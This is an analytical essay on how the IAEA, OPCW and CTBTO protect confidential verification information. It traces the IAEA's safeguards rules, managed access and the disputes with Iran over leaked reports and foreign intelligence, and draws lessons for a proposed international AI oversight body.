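# How the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO protect confidential information, and what an international AI body could take from them

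## Why verification bodies hold secrets, and who sees them

Three standing international organisations check whether states keep agreements on weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) with chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) with nuclear test explosions. Any state may join them, whatever its alliances, and the United States, Russia, China and Iran take part in all three. Their work gives them information that governments, companies and individuals want to keep secret, and each body has its own rules about who may see it.

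Those rules now interest people outside arms control because researchers and officials have proposed a comparable body for artificial intelligence. Its staff would handle AI companies' trade secrets and national defence matters, and their test records could show a reader how to misuse a system. AI has already come up at the OPCW, where Britain told members in November 2026 that the technology could change the chemical threat (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

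### What each body checks

States founded the IAEA in 1957. Its safeguards are a system of declarations, measurements and inspections for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly widened that work. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the treaty obliges every party without nuclear weapons to place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with samples, measurements, seals and camera recordings. Safeguards-confidential information is what the IAEA learns in this way and may not disclose outside set limits.

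Verification bodies hold a large amount of such information. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 190 states in 2024. The agency had only 180 members that November, according to its *List of Member States*, but non-members can also be bound to accept safeguards through agreements with it.

The OPCW verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 states parties (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, 2026). For years its main task was to watch members destroy their declared stockpiles. That work is largely complete, and *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) describes a shift towards monitoring the chemical industry and investigating alleged attacks. So inspectors now spend more of their time in commercial plants, whose owners have information to protect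 from competitors.

The CTBTO is still provisional because the 1996 test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) cites the CTBTO's count of 188 states that have signed and 179 that have ratified. Until the treaty takes effect, a preparatory commission does the work, and people usually mean that commission when they say "CTBTO".

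The commission already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations that detect shocks in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, the commission's executive secretary, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network will have 337 facilities and is more than 90 per cent ready. The commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force.

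### Who decides

Each organisation has a secretariat, a permanent staff who swear to serve the organisation and not their home countries. The secretariat runs the monitoring, analyses the results and alerts member states when something looks wrong. Member states, not the secretariat, decide whether a state has broken its obligations, usually through an executive body that includes only some of them. A conference of all members formally ranks above that body, though Findlay considers the executive body more important politically. If a case calls for binding sanctions, it goes to the United Nations Security Council.

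The table sets out the arrangements, with the procedures as Findlay describes them. For the CTBTO, most will apply only after the treaty enters into force.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 182 | 193 | 188 signatories, of which 179 have ratified |
| Executive body | Board of Governors, 35 states | Executive Council, 41 states | Executive Council, 51 states (future) |
| All members meet as | General Conference | Conference of the States Parties | Preparatory Commission (now) |
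| Who formally brings a case of non-compliance | The director general | A member state | A member state |
| How an inspection on suspicion starts | The secretariat may seek one without asking the Board | A member requests it, and it proceeds unless three quarters of the Council vote against | A member requests it, and the Council must vote in favour |

These procedures affect who needs the evidence and when. IAEA officials can build a case internally before any government sees it. At the OPCW, a government has to make the formal accusation, so at least one government must already know enough to do so. Findlay adds that secretariats can raise concerns with members informally without breaking confidentiality rules.

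The states that receive the evidence are not neutral judges either. Findlay compares non-compliance proceedings to an impeachment, which is political in substance despite its judicial language. India, Pakistan and Israel can sit on the IAEA Board and help judge cases under the NPT, which none of them has joined. An inspected state therefore has to consider which rivals will read what the secretariat passes on.

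### The common problem

A state admits inspectors only if it believes its secrets are safe with them. Formal powers matter less than one might expect. The IAEA has strong formal inspection rights, but by Findlay's account it has carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at Romania's invitation. The one time a director general demanded such an inspection, North Korea refused.

Some states have put their conditions for verification in writing. When China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, it declared that it accepted verification under the treaty but "firmly opposes the abuse of verification rights", including espionage (reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Iran declared on the same day that the evidence states gather by their own technical means should not include information obtained by spying.

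Failure to agree on inspections can also narrow what a treaty covers. Mayhew and colleagues write that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Their 1963 agreement banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, leaving underground tests legal. Each side relied on its own sensors and satellites to check the other.

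The other members, by contrast, need to see the grounds for a finding before they accept it, because they may have to vote against a partner or impose sanctions on it. An accused state will contest those grounds, and Findlay says that such states invariably attack the credibility of the secretariat and its head. Britain asked for more information in a statement of November 2026, which called on Sudan to investigate allegations that chemical weapons had been used there and to share the findings with the OPCW "transparently and in full". Britain did not treat the allegations as proven.

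The OPCW describes its confidentiality policy as an attempt to provide enough disclosure to demonstrate compliance while protecting the rest. Policies of this kind often use managed access and a need-to-know rule. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment or restricted routes, that keep inspectors from learning unrelated secrets. The need-to-know rule then restricts the confidential information they do collect to people whose duties require it.

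Discretion may also help resolve disputes, even when there are no secrets to protect. Mayhew and colleagues argue that concerns about cheating should be raised early and, where possible, in confidence, because governments find it hard to retreat from a public accusation. They draw this lesson from the 1987 INF Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. The lesson seems right, but it rests on one treaty between two powers. In a body with 193 members, a private conversation between the secretariat and the suspected state leaves nearly everyone else uninformed.

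### What a body might disclose

"Disclosure" can mean releasing any of three kinds of information, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for another. Underlying data are the declarations, measurements, samples or test records on which a conclusion rests. A finding is the conclusion, for instance that a state has or has not complied. Hazardous detail is information that would help someone cause the harm the body exists to prevent.

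A case from the IAEA shows the difference between data and findings. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to give technically credible explanations for traces of uranium at two undeclared sites, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). The laboratory results on those traces are underlying data. A conclusion that Iran's explanation is not credible would be a finding, and the agency could announce it without publishing the measurements, though other governments may not believe it.

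Hazardous detail is usually in the underlying data. A report may need to state that a laboratory made a nerve agent, but it can do so without giving the reaction steps. Leaving out hazardous detail is harder when that detail is also the proof, as it could be if the only convincing evidence of a weapons programme were a workable design.

The three bodies differ in how widely they share the information they collect. The IAEA keeps most safeguards data within its secretariat and reports findings to the Board, while the OPCW classifies information by sensitivity. The CTBTO sends its monitoring data, raw and analysed, to every signatory and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members learn the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected test within hours. Many have named an institution, such as an earthquake service,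 as their national data centre to receive and analyse the data. The CTBTO can be open more easily than the others because a seismic record contains little that a company or an army would want to hide.

### Four kinds of secret

Inspection records can contain secrets of very different kinds, and different people suffer when they get out.

- Commercial secrets belong to companies. An inspector who checks that a pesticide plant is not making weapons may learn its process conditions, its output and the names of its customers, all of which a competitor could use.
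- Military secrets concern a state's forces and defences. The INF Treaty gave inspectors managed access to missile bases, where they had to confirm that the banned missiles were gone without studying everything else on the site.
- Personal secrets concern individuals. Syria's minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, told the OPCW's conference in November 2026 that his government had helped the organisation to interview witnesses to the former regime's chemical weapons programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Exposure of a witness's name could put that person or their family in danger.
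- Weapons-related secrets concern how to make or use the weapon. Al-Saleh also said that Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages on the old programme. If any of those pages describe production methods, they would be of use to someone who wanted to start a new one.

A confidentiality rule based only on the owner's permission is inadequate for hazardous details. A company can agree to publish its own production figures, and a witness can choose to speak openly. A government can also agree to release a weapon design it owns, but the people the weapon might kill have not agreed to its release.

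### How confidentiality fails

A breach of confidentiality is the disclosure of protected information to someone not authorised to have it. Staff or a member state can leak the information, or an outsider can steal it. Confidentiality can also fail without a breach, when secrecy is so strict that member states cannot judge the body's findings.

In a staff leak, someone inside the secretariat passes on what they learned at work, whether for money, out of loyalty to a government or because they think their employer is hiding something. States have reason to try to arrange such leaks. Findlay repeats a claim that Saddam Hussein's Iraq tried to plant personnel in the IAEA secretariat to spy on its safeguards work, but his only cited evidence is *Saddam's Bombmaker*, a book by the Iraqi defector Khidir Hamza, and he reports no Iraqi reply. Suspicion alone can do serious damage. The United Nations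 Special Commission, which inspected Iraq in the 1990s, recruited people with intelligence experience, which Findlay thinks made operational sense. But the Security Council disbanded it, according to Findlay because its relationship with Western intelligence agencies looked too close. He does not base this explanation on a proven leak.

A member state can leak a document it was entitled to receive from the secretariat if it passes the document to a journalist or an ally. Kommersant noted that a draft resolution on Iran went to all 35 members of the IAEA Board in June 2026, and that each delegation could forward it to officials at home. A director general can dismiss an employee who leaks, but not a foreign diplomat, and when 35 governments have the same document, it may be impossible to tell which one leaked it.

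An intelligence service or a criminal group may steal secrets without an insider's help by breaking into the secretariat's network, a laboratory or a member state's ministry that holds a copy. Sharing information more widely gives them more places to try. Theft is less of a concern for the CTBTO because 188 states are already entitled to its data. It is more concerned about tampering, so it uses digital signatures and satellite timestamps to show that nobody has altered a record on its way to Vienna.

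Excessive secrecy is easier to overlook than a leak, but it can leave member states unable to tell whether the secretariat's findings are sound. When Hans Blix led the IAEA during its confrontation with Iraq, Iraq criticized him for being too hard and the United States criticized him for being too soft. Findlay suggests this may mean he struck the right balance, but an official who is wrong can also draw criticism from both sides. A government that can't see the underlying data has little basis for judging a finding except its opinion of the official.

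A secretariat that fears leaks and theft will make fewer copies of confidential documents and let fewer people read them, but then fewer people can check its conclusions. Institutions have also given more attention to breaches than to excessive secrecy. The OPCW, for example, has a Confidentiality Commission, a body of experts that settles disputes about breaches of confidentiality, but a member that believes it has received too little information cannot point to a breach.

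## The IAEA's rules on safeguards information

Suppose a company builds a hall of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, but the same machines can produce material for a bomb, so the IAEA wants to know the layout of the hall and where uranium enters and leaves it. The company wants to keep its technology from competitors, and its government also wants to keep it from countries that might use it to make a weapon.

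Several sets of rules apply to the design as it travels from the company to Vienna. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids the director general and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. Each state under safeguards also has its own agreement with the IAEA. NPT members without nuclear weapons use a standard text from 1972, the model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153). The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces it. States may add the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Also in 1997, the secretariat set out its own confidentiality regime in two papers, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959, which the Board endorsed. Staff regulations also bind individual employees.

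The table shows who may see the design at each stage.

| Where the design is | Who may see it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| With the operator and its government | Whoever national law allows | Model agreement, paragraphs 8 and 42: the state must supply design information |
| On the state's premises, if the state asks to keep it there | IAEA staff who come to examine it | Model agreement, paragraph 8 |
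| In the hall itself | Inspectors whom the state has accepted | Model agreement, paragraph 9; Protocol, Article 7 |
| In the IAEA's files | Staff who need it for safeguards duties | Statute, Article VII.F; model agreement, paragraph 5; Protocol, Article 15 |
| In a report to the Board | Board members, "to the extent necessary" | Model agreement, paragraph 5 |
| In a public document | Anyone, but only as summarised information | Model agreement, paragraph 5: the Board decides and the state agrees |

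### From the operator to the inspector

The IAEA gets the design from the state, not from the company. Under the model agreement, the state must supply it as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new plant. For the enrichment hall, the state must describe its purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the main equipment that handles uranium, the route the uranium takes and the operator's procedures for measuring it. The list does not include manufacturing drawings for the centrifuges. Under the general limit in paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities.

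The surest way for the IAEA to protect information is to ask for little of it, since it can't leak a document it never had. But how little it can ask for depends on what it has to find out. Checking a state's declared uranium takes less information than checking that the state has no secret plant. The second task is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol, so a state with a Protocol must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, outline its nuclear fuel plans for the next ten years and report related research, even if it involves no nuclear material.

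Under paragraph 46, a state may ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors keep accounts for each material balance area, a zone for which they can determine how much uranium comes in, goes out and remains. With a special area, they can compare what enters the sensitive step with what leaves it, and they need to see less of what happens in between.

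Under paragraph 8, the IAEA must examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises if the state asks, and the state need not send a copy. The state decides what counts as particularly sensitive, but it must keep the document readily available for the IAEA to examine again. Because there is no copy in Vienna, hackers cannot steal the document from there and officials there cannot pass it on. However, the IAEA's analysts have to travel to consult it and cannot compare it side by side with the other evidence in their files. They also depend on the state to show them the same document each time, although the IAEA may send inspectors to compare it with the actual hall.

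The state can accept or refuse each proposed inspector. The director general sends it the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and under the model agreement the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. A government that fears espionage by a rival can turn down that rival's nationals. If a state refuses so many candidates that inspections suffer, the director general can take the matter to the Board. The Additional Protocol changed the default, so a state that does not object within three months has accepted the inspector.

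Inspectors on a routine visit may have access only to agreed strategic points and the plant's records. The state may send its own people along, as long as they do not delay the inspectors. Paragraph 9 requires the IAEA to arrange visits to protect industrial secrets.

### Managed access

The Additional Protocol opened far more of the site, and its negotiators needed a way to limit what inspectors would learn there. Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access on three grounds:

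- to keep proliferation-sensitive information from spreading;
- to meet requirements of safety or of physical protection, meaning guards, barriers and other defences against theft and sabotage;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

Managed access must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

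States argued for months over the grounds for protecting information. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the dispute through the committee's records. Germany wanted a right to protect "classified" information, and reminded the committee that it had kept centrifuge technology secret since the late 1950s under a joint agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The Netherlands objected that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified, and the committee left the word out. Germany still got much of what it wanted, because the final text covers proliferation-sensitive information. That ground protects hazardous details as well as owners' interests, which matters because the IAEA's inspectors come from many countries.

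As Rosenthal and colleagues read the rules, the state decides which items fall within a protected category, so it alone judges what is commercially sensitive. The IAEA decides which inspection activities are necessary, and managed access cannot prevent those. Greece wanted the IAEA's right to decide this written into the text, but the chairman thought that unnecessary because there was already a general understanding that the IAEA would decide. The IAEA's authority here therefore rests partly on the negotiating record, and a state in a dispute could object that the words are not in the treaty.

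The short notice for some visits is another weak point. Inspectors already at a site may ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. States may tell the IAEA in advance which places will need managed access. South Africa called this impractical because no state could keep such a list up to date for every building, but the secretariat reported that the procedure had worked easily in field trials. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how the state and the IAEA should agree on the arrangements within two hours.

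Under Article 14, the state must let the IAEA's cameras and sensors transmit their data to headquarters, even when no inspector is present. The arrangements must take account of commercially sensitive information and of designs the state considers particularly sensitive. If either side asks, they write down the details in a separate agreement.

### Inside the secretariat

Once information about the hall reaches Vienna, paragraph 5 of the model agreement applies to it. The IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. With a few exceptions, it may not publish anything it learns under the agreement or pass it to any state, organisation or person. This ban covers even information that nobody has marked as secret. One exception lets safeguards staff see specific information under the need-to-know rule.

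The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how the secretariat applied these rules at the time. This Board paper was marked for restricted distribution but is now publicly available on a law blog. The safeguards department kept its computer network separate from the rest of the IAEA's and logged all activity on it. Staff kept classified papers in safes inside secure offices and encrypted their laptops and USB sticks. Internal and external auditors checked these arrangements, and the secretariat was strengthening them against a growing number of sophisticated cyber-attacks.

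Quite a few people read a state's file, even under a need-to-know rule. A group of specialists led by a country officer evaluated each state. The group's report then went through a review in its division before going to the division's director, a departmental committee and a quality-assurance section. The IAEA listed both availability and confidentiality as security goals, because analysts have to combine information. For example, an analyst can learn little from a trace of uranium found in an enrichment hall without knowing what the operator declared.

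Laboratory staff can analyse a sample without knowing whose plant it came from. In the mid-1990s the IAEA began to collect environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces for tiny particles, starting at enrichment plants and in shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), internal guidelines kept the samples anonymous throughout the analysis. The secretariat then compared the results with the operations the state had declared and prepared a report to discuss with the state. Paragraph 90 of the model agreement requires the IAEA to inform the state of inspection results and the conclusions drawn from them.

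The duty of confidentiality continues after an employee leaves. Under Staff Regulation 1.06, staff may not give unpublished official information to any person or government, except in the course of their duties or with the director general's authorisation, and "these obligations shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat". Iran quoted the regulation in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). By 2014 all employees had to sign a confidentiality undertaking before getting access to any IAEA information, and again when they left.

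Brazil pointed out during the Protocol negotiations that this promise is difficult to enforce against a retired inspector. Germany proposed that every member state should treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. That would have given prosecutors a legal basis for charges, but the Protocol contains no such duty. A state could hold the IAEA itself responsible under international law, as the secretariat noted, but compensation would not make a leaked centrifuge design secret again.

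### The bargain of 1996–97

Iraq's violations, revealed in 1991, had convinced many governments that checking declared material was not enough. The secretariat asked for wider powers, and in June 1996 the Board set up a committee to negotiate them. The Board's chairman made confidentiality a condition from the start. In his summing-up, he recorded members' concern that strict rules should apply both to the information the IAEA received and to the whole verification process.

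Sixty-one states attended the first session in July. Japan complained that the draft protocol promised a "stringent regime" but contained no mechanism for one, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality. Spain wanted the text to spell out the IAEA's responsibilities if information leaked. In October South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors obeyed the rules. The Protocol does not provide for such a body, so it has no counterpart to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission.

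The secretariat agreed that the draft needed more detail, but it did not want procedures in a treaty because it would have to keep improving them. The committee accepted this argument. Article 15 requires a stringent regime with general principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The article does not set penalties or specify who investigates a leak. It also contains no classification grades or declassification rules, so these are left to the regime and the secretariat's own policy.

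The secretariat was probably right about flexibility, since a treaty annex written in 1997 would have contained little about encrypting USB sticks. But the choice means that an inspected state must rely on the Board, which may include its rivals, to keep the rules strict.

Britain saw the article as protecting information gained through the new Protocol. Germany, Iran, the United States and other states insisted on one set of rules for all safeguards information, whichever agreement it came from, and they prevailed.

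The secretariat submitted GOV/2897, the main paper on the regime, in February 1997. According to Iran's letter to the IAEA, the committee drafted the Protocol on the assumption that the Board would adopt the regime first or at the same time. In March, the Board gave the regime a general endorsement but asked for a supplement, to be written with advice from experts. On 15 May, it approved the model Protocol, and therefore wider access, before the confidentiality rules were complete. The experts met in November, the secretariat submitted the supplement, GOV/2959, later that month, and the Board then adopted it. This sequence may have mattered little in practice, because each state still had to conclude its own protocol and could wait for the supplement.

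In 1996 the stronger argument for change was that states were about to hand over much more information and wanted better protection for it. Few of the negotiators argued that the existing system had failed, and Spain said that the IAEA had never had a problem with confidentiality. Rosenthal and colleagues, writing in 2010, knew of no violation of paragraph 5, although Iran had formally complained about leaks in 2005.

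### What the Board may see

Facts about the enrichment hall can leave the secretariat when the director general reports to the Board. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA may give the Board "specific information" about safeguards in a state, but only to the extent necessary for the IAEA to fulfil its responsibilities under the agreement. The rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1960s, before the model agreement, contain this exception in almost the same words.

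The Board needs some detail because, under paragraph 19, it decides whether the IAEA can verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and it relies on what the director general reports. Suppose that samples from the hall contain uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Board members would need to know the level, where inspectors took the samples and how the operator explained the result. They would hardly need the layout of the pipes. It is harder to decide whether they should see the number and type of centrifuges, because a Board member could use that information to estimate how soon the state might be able to make a bomb, but an enemy could use it to choose targets.

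Paragraph 5 does not specify who decides what is necessary. The director general makes the first judgement when he writes a report, and the inspected state may think he has included too much. In its 2021 letter, Iran argued that the detail in reports on its programme was neither required nor compatible with the confidentiality rules. The IAEA Board of Governors took a different view in a November 2025 resolution on Iran, recognising the need for continued reporting that gives the Board objective, technical information (IAEA, 2025).

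Both sides can find support in the text. "Only" and "necessary" are restrictive words, and a state that accepted inspections on those terms can reasonably expect the director general to justify each detail. But the Board is part of the IAEA, so the responsibilities that define what is necessary include the Board's own duty to judge the evidence. The broader reading is more convincing when the Board has to decide on a specific suspicion than when a regular update repeats production figures and no decision is due.

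A state that objects has no quick remedy. It can ask the Board to consider how to interpret the agreement, but the Board's members are the governments that wanted the information. If negotiation fails, most disputes can go to arbitration, but a dispute about the Board's finding on diversion cannot. Even when arbitration is available, all 35 Board members would have read the report before the three arbitrators ruled.

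The Board can also share safeguards findings more widely. If it finds that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, paragraph 19 allows it to report under Article XII.C of the Statute, which provides for reports to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The director general's report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), went to the Board and the Security Council at the same time, as the Board had requested.

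### What everyone else receives

Paragraph 5 names the Board as a recipient of specific information and gives other member states no equivalent right. Those states still have a say in how safeguards work in general. Before the IAEA issued its 2014 paper, for example, the secretariat held six technical meetings with member states and posted its presentations on GovAtom, a website for member governments. Such meetings can explain how the IAEA evaluates an enrichment plant without revealing what it knows about a particular one.

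The rule for publication is stricter. The IAEA may publish summarised information about the nuclear material under safeguards in a state only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree. Under the rules of the 1960s, the Board could publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without asking the state.

Most readers outside the secretariat depend on general conclusions. The secretariat gives the Board an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, and the IAEA publishes a safeguards statement with its conclusions for groups of states. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the annual reports contain general information about the Protocol's results but not the results for individual states. According to their figures, 82 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force in 2007. For 47 of them, the secretariat concluded that all nuclear material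 remained in peaceful activities. For the other 35, it concluded only that *declared* nuclear material did, because it was still evaluating whether those states had any undeclared material or activities.

An attentive reader can tell from that one word that the IAEA has not finished looking for hidden material. The word does not reveal what inspectors saw in an enrichment hall, what the samples contained or which questions remain open. It is also not an accusation, because the secretariat had found no sign that declared material had been diverted from peaceful use in any of the 82 states.

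## Iran and the IAEA: leaked reports, stolen documents and lost access

The IAEA publishes only general conclusions about most states, but much detail about Iran has become public. The director general has reported to the Board specifically on Iran since March 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). An exile group had exposed part of Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, and the Los Angeles Times (2005) wrote that Western governments suspected the country of trying to build a bomb. Only governments are entitled to a new report at first, but journalists have repeatedly obtained copies within a day or so.

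Iran says these leaks put its facilities and scientists in danger. The IAEA has accused Iran of obtaining confidential IAEA documents. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again from February 2026. By November 2026, inspectors could enter only the Bushehr power plant. The table sorts the complaints by the kind of failure each would be if true.

| When | Complaint | Kind of failure | Public evidence |
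|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Reports reached the press before the Board met | Leak by staff or a member state | Yes: dated articles and copies |
| 2018–2024 | The IAEA used foreign intelligence that Iran rejects | Excessive secrecy | Partial: the IAEA admits using such information but does not publish it |
| 2021 | Reports on Iran contain needless detail | No breach: the IAEA includes the detail deliberately | Yes: the reports themselves |
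| 2021 | A former official broke his duty of secrecy | Staff leak | None in Iran's letter |
| 2025 | Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents | Theft or staff leak | The IAEA's statement, without the proof behind it |
| 2025–2026 | The IAEA passed information to Iran's enemies | Leak by the secretariat | Images shown by Iranian state media |
| November 2026 | A report and private letters reached the press | Leak, source unknown | Yes: published texts |

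### Reports that reached the press first

In March 2005, Iran's delegate, Cyrus Nasseri, complained to the IAEA Board that information given to the agency in confidence had come out despite repeated requests, and that threats of attack made the disclosures more serious. He also wanted an end to electronic eavesdropping, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Expresses Concern to IAEA on Revelations of Confidential Information* (2005).

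In September 2005 Iran sent the IAEA a long defence of its nuclear programme, which the secretariat circulated as *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran complained that restricted reports had "always been released to the western media" before the Board met. It also asked the IAEA to bear in mind that Israel or armed opposition groups might attack Iran's facilities.

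"Always" may be an exaggeration, but the dates from that autumn support Iran's claim. The IAEA issued a report on 2 September, and the Los Angeles Times described its contents the next day. The director general, ElBaradei (2005), presented the report on 19 September in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*. The journalist S. Varadarajan posted the IAEA's restricted report of 18 November 2005 in full on his blog on 21 November, three days before the Board met.

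The most recent example in Iran's September document was a statement by the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards about Iran's plutonium research. Iran said Western media had received the statement before he gave it to the Board in June. A copy marked "highly confidential" is now on a public website as the IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005), but that doesn't show when the statement leaked. According to Iran, the selective leak of technical material confused almost every member of the Board.

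It is unclear who supplied any of these documents. It could have been a staff member or a government that had received a copy. Iran said that ElBaradei had expressed concern and told his staff to respect confidentiality, but that it had seen no tangible result. An instruction to staff would not have stopped a government from leaking.

The early release of regular reports probably revealed few of Iran's secrets, since Iran mentioned in the same document that earlier reports were already on the IAEA's website. But the early release meant that Board members had read newspaper accounts of a report before Iran could respond to it in the meeting. Iran also said that confidential information about its military sites had become public. That would be much more serious, but Iran gave no example.

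On 25 March 2007 Iran announced that it would no longer give the IAEA advance notice of planned nuclear facilities. Its spokesman called this a response to a UN Security Council resolution. Four days later, Iran gave another reason in a confidential letter, saying that it had to protect information that could help the United States and Israel while they were threatening to attack. That letter also reached the press, and the news story *Iran: Attack fears spurred nuclear block* quoted it. Iran was still refusing to give early notice in May 2025, as *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) notes.

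### Intelligence from other governments

Iran has also complained about evidence from foreign intelligence services. It says that such material is false and that the IAEA has no right to act on it.

The dispute is older than the Iranian case. In *IAEA Verification Activities*, Maslov and Ustinov (2020), two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, trace it to 1991. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme that year led Hans Blix to ask governments for intelligence, and he proposed that two specialists, answering directly to him, should receive and assess it. Western countries supported him, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, feared that the IAEA would come to operate on information from national spy agencies. The Board did not settle the question, and the secretariat began to use such information anyway. In 2014 the secretariat described its procedures for the first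 time, saying that it reviewed the material critically and checked it against other safeguards information.

In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli intelligence had taken half a ton of secret documents from Iran. Israel shared them with the IAEA, and that September Netanyahu accused the agency of doing nothing with them. Yukiya Amano, then director general, replied that the IAEA took no information at face value.

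In 2020 the IAEA reported that it had asked Iran for access to two undeclared sites. It did not mention the Israeli archive in its reports. Iran answered that papers based on "the intelligence services' fabricated information" gave the IAEA no right to make such requests. The Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to allow access, but Russia and China voted against it and seven members abstained. Iran has kept to its position. Its state news agency, IRNA (2024), carried a statement that the IAEA's assessments rested on "unreliable information and unauthentic documents".

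Both sides have a reasonable concern. A government that supplies intelligence wants to protect how it was obtained, and may stop supplying any if the IAEA shows everything to the accused state. But without seeing a whole document, the accused state will find it hard to rebut, and other Board members cannot judge whether it is genuine. According to Maslov and Ustinov, Russia wants the IAEA to use such information in its conclusions only if the secretariat is ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. Western governments call this micromanagement. The Russian rule would be fairer to the accused state, but that state would also learn what its adversaries know.

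Inspectors can partly solve this problem by collecting their own evidence. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA entered two of the suspected sites, Marivan and Varamin, in 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at both. Those particles are evidence whether or not the Israeli papers are authentic. Iran then had to explain them, and in June 2025 the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran's explanations were not technically credible, according to UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*. Inspectors can therefore use a secret tip to decide where to look without making it the main evidence for a finding.

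### Iran's demands of 2021

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharib Abadi, set out his government's complaints in the letter of February 2021, which the IAEA circulated to members. Iran had objected in 2005 mainly to the early release of reports, but it now also argued that the Board could not publish a report on Iran without Iran's consent, and that the director general should include much less information in it.

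Gharib Abadi complained that the reports gave amounts of nuclear material in grams and described how facilities were built and operated. Under a supplement to Iran's safeguards agreement, he wrote, the IAEA could publish only a list of facilities and the types and amounts of material, with the amounts in effective kilograms, a unit that combines the weight of uranium with its enrichment. He also objected to the secretariat's technical briefings for governments, which he called very detailed, and wanted every report on Iran stamped "confidential" instead of "restricted distribution".

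He then objected to GovAtom, the website for member governments. Iran said more than 1,000 people could open the reports there, including diplomats who had left their missions but still had active accounts. Iran wanted the IAEA to send reports only to members of the Board. It also complained that the UN Security Council released its copies before the Board had decided whether to publish the reports.

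The figure of 1,000 comes from Iran, but a leak from a system anywhere near that size would be very hard to trace. The IAEA could close the accounts of departed diplomats without depriving any government of information. Limiting the reports to 35 governments would do more harm, because it would keep them from other members that also have to decide whether to support sanctions on Iran or sell it nuclear equipment.

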